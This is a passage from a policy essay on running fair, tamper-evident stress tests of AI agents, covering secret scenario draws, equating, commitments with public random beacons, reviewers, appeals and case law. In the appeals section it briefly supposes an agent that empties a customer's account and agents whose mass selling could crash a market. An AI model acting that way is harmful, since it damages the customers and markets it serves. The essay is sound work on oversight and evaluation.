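Wohnig and colleagues similarly argue that the fairest scores for AI models come from tests written before the models' release, kept secret, given to every model at the same time and then discarded. They admit that this requires a constant supply of good new tests. Their prototype testing platform, PeerBench, instead prioritizes scoring models whenever developers ask, so models that arrive at different times get different questions.

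### Correcting for a hard year

A single draw of scenarios is the same for everyone in one year, but it may be harder than the next year's draw. Exam boards correct for this with a method called equating, in which they repeat some of last year's questions. If this year's candidates do as well as last year's on the repeated questions but worse on the rest, the board concludes that the new questions are harder and lowers the pass mark.

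A supervisor can avoid repeating scenarios, which invites tuning, by doing something that an exam board can't: giving both exams to the same candidates with no memory of the first. It can keep a set of frozen reference agents, unavailable to developers, and run them on each year's draw. The simplest correction is:

new pass mark = old pass mark + change in the reference agents' average score

Suppose the old pass mark was 75 per cent of scenarios, and the reference agents averaged 72 per cent last year and 66 per cent this year. The new pass mark is 75 + (66 − 72) = 69 per cent. The supervisor should publish the formula before the test and run the reference agents before it sees any developer's score. Otherwise the adjustment would look as if it had been made to help a developer that failed.

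The reference agents will become a poor guide to difficulty as technology changes, because a scenario that defeats a three-year-old agent may be easy for a new one. The supervisor therefore has to replace some reference agents regularly and run old and new ones together for a year to link their scores. Equating also can't help a developer whose draw was of average difficulty but happened to target all its agent's weaknesses. That developer needs a larger draw or a second attempt.

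### Proving that nobody rigged the draw

Randomness makes cheating easy to hide, because any result the draw could have produced looks legitimate. A supervisor that wanted to fail the agent with 32 strong families could secretly rerun its selection program until a bad draw came up. Ten attempts would give it an 87 per cent chance of finding one. Kroll and colleagues (2017) point out in *Accountable Algorithms* that a computer can try millions of draws in minutes, while a machine that tumbles numbered balls can produce only a few an hour.

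Publishing the program wouldn't prove that a draw was fair, because the code shows how a draw works but not how many times someone ran it. The US diversity visa lottery, which awards about 50,000 residence permits a year, had this problem. Its software took random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody could repeat a draw to check it. Some applicants suspected favouritism, and winners risked reprisals from people who thought they had secretly helped the United States. Officials also announced incorrect results for the 2012 lottery because of programming errors and lax management.

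Kroll and colleagues propose a remedy that combines commitments with public random numbers. A commitment works like a sealed envelope that everyone can see. The published fingerprint doesn't reveal the secret file, but anyone who later receives the file can check that it matches. For the supervisor of the 12 developers' agents, the procedure could go like this:

1. The supervisor puts each of its 40 scenario families in a separate numbered file. It publishes the program that will choose 8 of them.
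2. It chooses a secret number and publishes 41 commitments, one for each family and one for the secret number. It adds a long random key to each file before calculating the fingerprint, because otherwise a developer could guess the contents and test the guess.
3. It makes frozen copies of the agents.
4. It announces which future random number it will use, such as the first that a named public service releases after noon on 1 March.
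5. When the number appears, the program combines it with the secret number to make a seed, the starting value for the draw. It calculates a fingerprint of the seed together with each family's number and selects the 8 families with the lowest fingerprints.
6. After the test, the supervisor publishes the secret number, the 8 files and their keys. Anyone can check them against the commitments, run the program and get the same 8 families.

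The supervisor can't control the draw because it fixed its secret number before the public one existed. Developers can't work out the result on 1 March because they don't have the secret number. The separate commitments let the supervisor open the 8 files it used and keep the other 32 sealed for later rounds.

The supervisor could still refuse to open a commitment, perhaps by claiming to have lost the key. Outsiders would know that something was wrong but not what. Kroll and colleagues suggest that an oversight body could assume the worst about the missing file, as courts sometimes do when a party destroys evidence. Here, the supervisor could promise in advance not to count any round whose commitment it can't open.

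A zero-knowledge proof is a more advanced tool that would let the supervisor show immediately that it had followed the rule, without revealing the secret number or the families. The visa lottery needs something like this because it can never publish applicants' personal details. A stress test needs it less if the supervisor opens the files within a few weeks.

### Where the random number comes from

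The procedure is only as reliable as the draw that produces its public random number. Insiders have rigged official lotteries. Kroll and colleagues describe an employee of an American lottery association who installed software on the draw computer and used what he learned to buy winning tickets. Even an honest draw can be biased, as in the 1969 US draft lottery, which favoured some birth months over others.

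One working service, the Colorado University Randomness Beacon (CURBy), publishes random numbers daily. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) built it with the University of Colorado Boulder and describes it in *NIST and Partners Use Quantum Mechanics to Make a Factory for Random Numbers* (2025). The equipment creates pairs of linked particles of light, sends them to separate laboratories and measures them 250,000 times a second. According to quantum physics, nobody can predict the individual measurements. A program turns millions of them into a number of 512 binary digits, far more than the supervisor needs to choose among the 77 million possible draws of 8 families from 40.

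CURBy also fingerprints the data at each stage, so users can trace a number back to the measurements and notice later tampering. NIST lists random selection for audits among CURBy's uses. In its first 40 days, CURBy succeeded in 7,434 of 7,454 attempts. Even a rare failure matters if a supervisor has announced in advance which future number it will use, because a supervisor free to choose the replacement can pick one that suits it. The announcement should therefore also specify a replacement, such as the next number CURBy publishes.

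Some developers may not trust a service run by a government agency. Kroll and colleagues note that people were suspicious of NIST's earlier beacon after revelations that the National Security Agency had probably put a back door into one of NIST's standards for random numbers. An alternative is drand, software that the League of Entropy, a voluntary group of organisations, has used to run a public service since 2019. Supporters include the internet company Cloudflare and the University of Chile. Each member holds part of a secret key and signs part of a message. Once enough members have signed, the software combines their parts into one signature and calculates the random number from it. Anyone can check the signature, and a few dishonest members can't predict or choose the number.

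drand's documentation criticises NIST's beacon on the ground that users can't verify its numbers. That is one provider's view of another, and it fits poorly with NIST's account of CURBy, whose data users can trace. The supervisor doesn't have to take sides, because it can combine numbers from both services. The result is unpredictable as long as at least one of them is honest and neither can see the other's number before fixing its own.

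### A fair draw from a bad pool

All this proves only that the supervisor followed its own rule. Kroll and colleagues make the same point about verified software, where a proof that a program matches its specification doesn't show that the specification is lawful or sensible. The pool might contain 40 versions of the same payment outage, or a scenario that no agent could pass, and the draw would still pass verification. The supervisor could also have filled some files with nonsense, which nobody would discover until a draw selected them.

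In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, Kim (2017) objects more broadly to Kroll and colleagues' approach. She argues that randomisation and preset constraints can't rule out bias, because its causes often lie in society and not in the code. A pool of test scenarios can be biased in a similar way. If the people who write it all know large online marketplaces well, they may include few scenarios about the problems of small suppliers. Every draw will then favour developers whose agents serve large firms, even though nobody intended it.

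The supervisor can find some of these faults by inviting comments on the scenario families, samples and scoring rules before it uses the test. For example, a developer might point out that agents in one industry have a legal duty to keep delivering during a payment outage, so a rule that rewards stopping would penalise them for obeying the law. The supervisor should publish its replies, including its reasons for rejecting any objection. Developers will tend to ask for easier tests, as banks did when the Fed published its draft scenarios, so the supervisor also needs comments from the agents' customers and from independent researchers.

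Small procedural rules can prevent many disputes. Cruz and Aji want organisers to decide before the test what happens if an agent runs out of time or the network fails. Their example is a rule that allows one retry, and only after a temporary equipment fault. They would also require tasks from several fields, so that one skill doesn't dominate the overall score. They would publish results for each task, because a developer that sees only "5 of 8" can't tell whether its agent has a serious weakness or met a faulty scenario.

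### Independent reviewers

People who comment on sample scenarios can't find mistakes in the secret ones, so the supervisor needs reviewers who can see the live pool but have no stake in the result.

In PeerBench, at least three reviewers rate each test, and the platform shows them small portions of it in a form they can read but not copy, such as images. The portions are chosen using a public source of randomness, so an author can't prepare a few good questions for inspection and hide bad ones among the rest. The reviewers check that the material matches the author's commitment and rerun the scoring to confirm the published results.

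Reviewing a random sample works for a collection of thousands of questions but not for a pool of 40 families. If 5 of the 40 are faulty, a reviewer who reads 8 at random has a 31 per cent chance of missing all the faulty ones. The supervisor should let its reviewers read the whole pool. Adding three reviewers to the 15 people with access in the earlier calculation would raise the yearly risk of a leak from 14 to about 17 per cent, which seems justified to find faults before they affect anyone's result.

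PeerBench rates reviewers by how closely their judgements match the eventual consensus, and it can remove those who repeatedly disagree. This discourages careless or dishonest ratings, but it also makes a reviewer who finds a fault that everyone else missed look unreliable. A supervisor should instead judge reviewers on their written reasons, and check later whether the scenarios they criticised caused problems.

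The reviewers' report can be public even if the scenarios aren't. It might state that all 40 families match their descriptions, that a person playing the agent's part could pass each one, and that the reviewers asked for changes to six. This gives developers some assurance before the test, though they still have to trust the reviewers until the supervisor publishes the scenarios.

### Publication and appeals after the test

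Publishing the scenarios after a test lets developers and outsiders check the supervisor's work. PeerBench publishes each retired test with its score logs, the models' responses and the reviews. Cruz and Aji suggest releasing the tasks and scoring software two to four weeks after the results, and keeping a small bank of unused tasks for later years.

Publishing a scenario immediately would sometimes be dangerous. If a certain pattern of false prices made 9 of the 12 agents sell at once, publishing it would show people how to crash the market. Cruz and Aji discuss a similar problem with tasks that reveal security flaws. They suggest delaying publication, removing the most dangerous details or warning the affected developers first. The supervisor could give developers a deadline to fix the fault and publish the scenario after it passes. Until then, an independent reviewer could check the results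 in private.

The records of a shared simulation also contain rivals' secrets. A developer might argue that its agent failed only because another developer's agent behaved absurdly, but it would need to see that agent's orders to prove this. The supervisor could show the developer its own agent's full record and a summary of the other agents' records, and give an independent reviewer the complete file.

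The appeal itself should go to people who neither wrote the scenarios nor ran the test. They can settle different objections in different ways:

| Developer's objection | How to check it | Remedy if the objection is right |
|---|---|---|
| The scoring software made a mistake | Recalculate the result from the logs | Correct the software and rescore every agent |
| The simulation broke down | Rerun the frozen copies | Replace the faulty run for every agent |
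| Nobody could have passed the scenario | Have a person or a specially trained agent try it | Use a spare family and rescore everyone |
| The agent was unlucky | Check whether it missed the pass mark narrowly | A second draw, if the published rules allow one |

The supervisor has to decide whether its restrictions on an agent apply while the developer appeals. It might let a developer keep running an agent that failed a scenario about late deliveries but suspend one that emptied a customer's account.

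Banks can ask the Federal Reserve to reconsider their stress capital buffers, a process that its 2025 proposal covers along with the new disclosures. In August 2024, while most details of its models were still secret, the Fed cut Goldman Sachs's requirement from 6.4 to 6.2 per cent after the bank supplied more information about some of its past expenses. The case shows that an appeal can succeed without full disclosure, but Goldman was arguing about its own expenses, which it knew well. A bank that suspected a faulty equation in the Fed's models would have had much less evidence to support an appeal.

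### Open procedures and secret scenarios

Esposito and Zhang (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Ceiling* that a supervisor of this kind should be open about its procedures but keep test questions secret while they are in use. It should tell outsiders who controls the test, how the questions are written, how it chooses experts, how it checks for leaks and when it retires old material.

The argument rests on a simple model of how a test's validity, meaning how much its scores reveal about real ability, changes over time:

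next year's validity = (1 − share lost) × this year's validity + renewal

Publishing live questions makes a test lose validity faster, because developers can tune to them. Publishing the procedures helps renew its validity, because people who have to account for their work maintain the test better. Suppose validity starts at 100 and renewal adds 10 points a year. If a secret test loses 10 per cent of its validity a year, it stays at 100. If a test with published questions loses 40 per cent a year, it falls to 70 after one year and 52 after two, and eventually settles at 25.

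These numbers are only illustrative, and Esposito and Zhang assume the direction of each effect instead of measuring it. Publishing questions also lets outsiders find mistakes in them, a benefit their model leaves out. OpenAI found serious flaws in most of the SWE-bench Verified tasks it reviewed, which it could do because the tasks were public. Publishing scenarios after use keeps much of this benefit, but the supervisor learns of a mistake only after it has affected a round of results.

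A closed test also gives whoever runs it a great deal of power. Wohnig and colleagues object that private benchmarks "shift epistemic authority to the curator", who alone controls access to the test, its content and its scoring. Everyone else has to trust the curator about what a good result means.

Esposito and Zhang share this concern and expect companies to put more pressure on a test's designers as more money or regulation depends on the scores. A company can improve its score without having anyone falsify a result, by persuading the designers to leave out what its product does badly or to retire a question it keeps failing. In the running example, a large developer whose agents handle false price data poorly might lobby the supervisor to drop that family of scenarios as unrealistic. Neither the commitments nor the random draw would reveal this, because the scenarios would be gone before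 either took place.

Wohnig and colleagues propose giving control to a board with rotating members from several institutions, and publishing summaries of each test's topics and difficulty. A supervisor could also publish a list of every scenario family it has introduced, changed or dropped, with the reasons and who asked for the change. These measures spread the authority among more people but don't remove it. As with scenario authors, few people are qualified to sit on the board, and many of them may have worked for the developers or hope to.

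### What the law requires

In the United States, the rules of a test and one developer's result raise different legal questions. The Administrative Procedure Act, which the banks relied on in their suit against the Fed, generally requires public comment before an agency adopts a rule. Courts have also expected agencies to disclose the evidence behind a rule. In *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), a federal appeals court sent back pollution limits for cement plants because the Environmental Protection Agency had not disclosed its test results and methods in time for companies to respond. By the same reasoning, a supervisor that wrote a pass mark into a binding rule would probably have to disclose the evidence for that mark.

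Taking away a developer's right to operate because of a test result raises the issue of due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair treatment by the government. Kroll and colleagues derive two basic requirements from it: the authority must apply the same procedure to everyone, and it must not design that procedure to disadvantage a particular person. Commitments help meet both, because they show that the supervisor fixed its scenarios before it saw the results and used the same ones for every developer. But due process can also require that people have a chance to dispute the evidence against them.

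The closest American case may be *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017). The district used scores from a private company's secret formula in deciding which teachers to dismiss, and the teachers had no way to check their scores. A federal court in Texas let their due process claim go to trial. It said the company could keep its trade secrets, but the remedy might be to stop the district from using the scores in dismissals. The two sides settled before a final ruling.

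Courts have been more willing to accept secrecy about the questions themselves. In *Detroit Edison v. National Labor Relations Board* (1979), the Supreme Court overturned an order that an employer give a union its aptitude tests and the employees' answer sheets, partly because the tests would lose their value if the questions became known. The case was a labour dispute between private parties, so it doesn't settle what a government agency may withhold from a company it is about to restrict.

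Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights requires EU authorities to hear people before taking a measure against them, give reasons, and let them see their file. They may limit access to the file to protect legitimate confidentiality and business secrecy. National authorities have similar duties under general principles of EU law when they apply that law.

EU courts have allowed considerable secrecy in competitive exams. In *Parliament v Innamorati* (1996), the Court of Justice ruled that telling an unsuccessful candidate for an EU job his marks gave him adequate reasons, and that the selection board could keep its marking criteria secret. A supervisor could cite this case to defend a secret scoring model. But a supervisor may be taking an existing product off the market, whereas a recruitment board is choosing among people who don't yet have the job, so a court could reasonably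 demand fuller reasons from the supervisor.

None of these cases involved a random test or an AI agent, but they suggest that secret scenarios are easier to defend than a secret scoring model, especially if the supervisor publishes the scenarios after use. A developer that can see the scenario and its agent's behaviour, but not how the supervisor calculated the failing score, is in much the same position as the Houston teachers. The supervisor could let an independent expert check the calculation in confidence, but a court might still decide that the developer has a right to check it itself.
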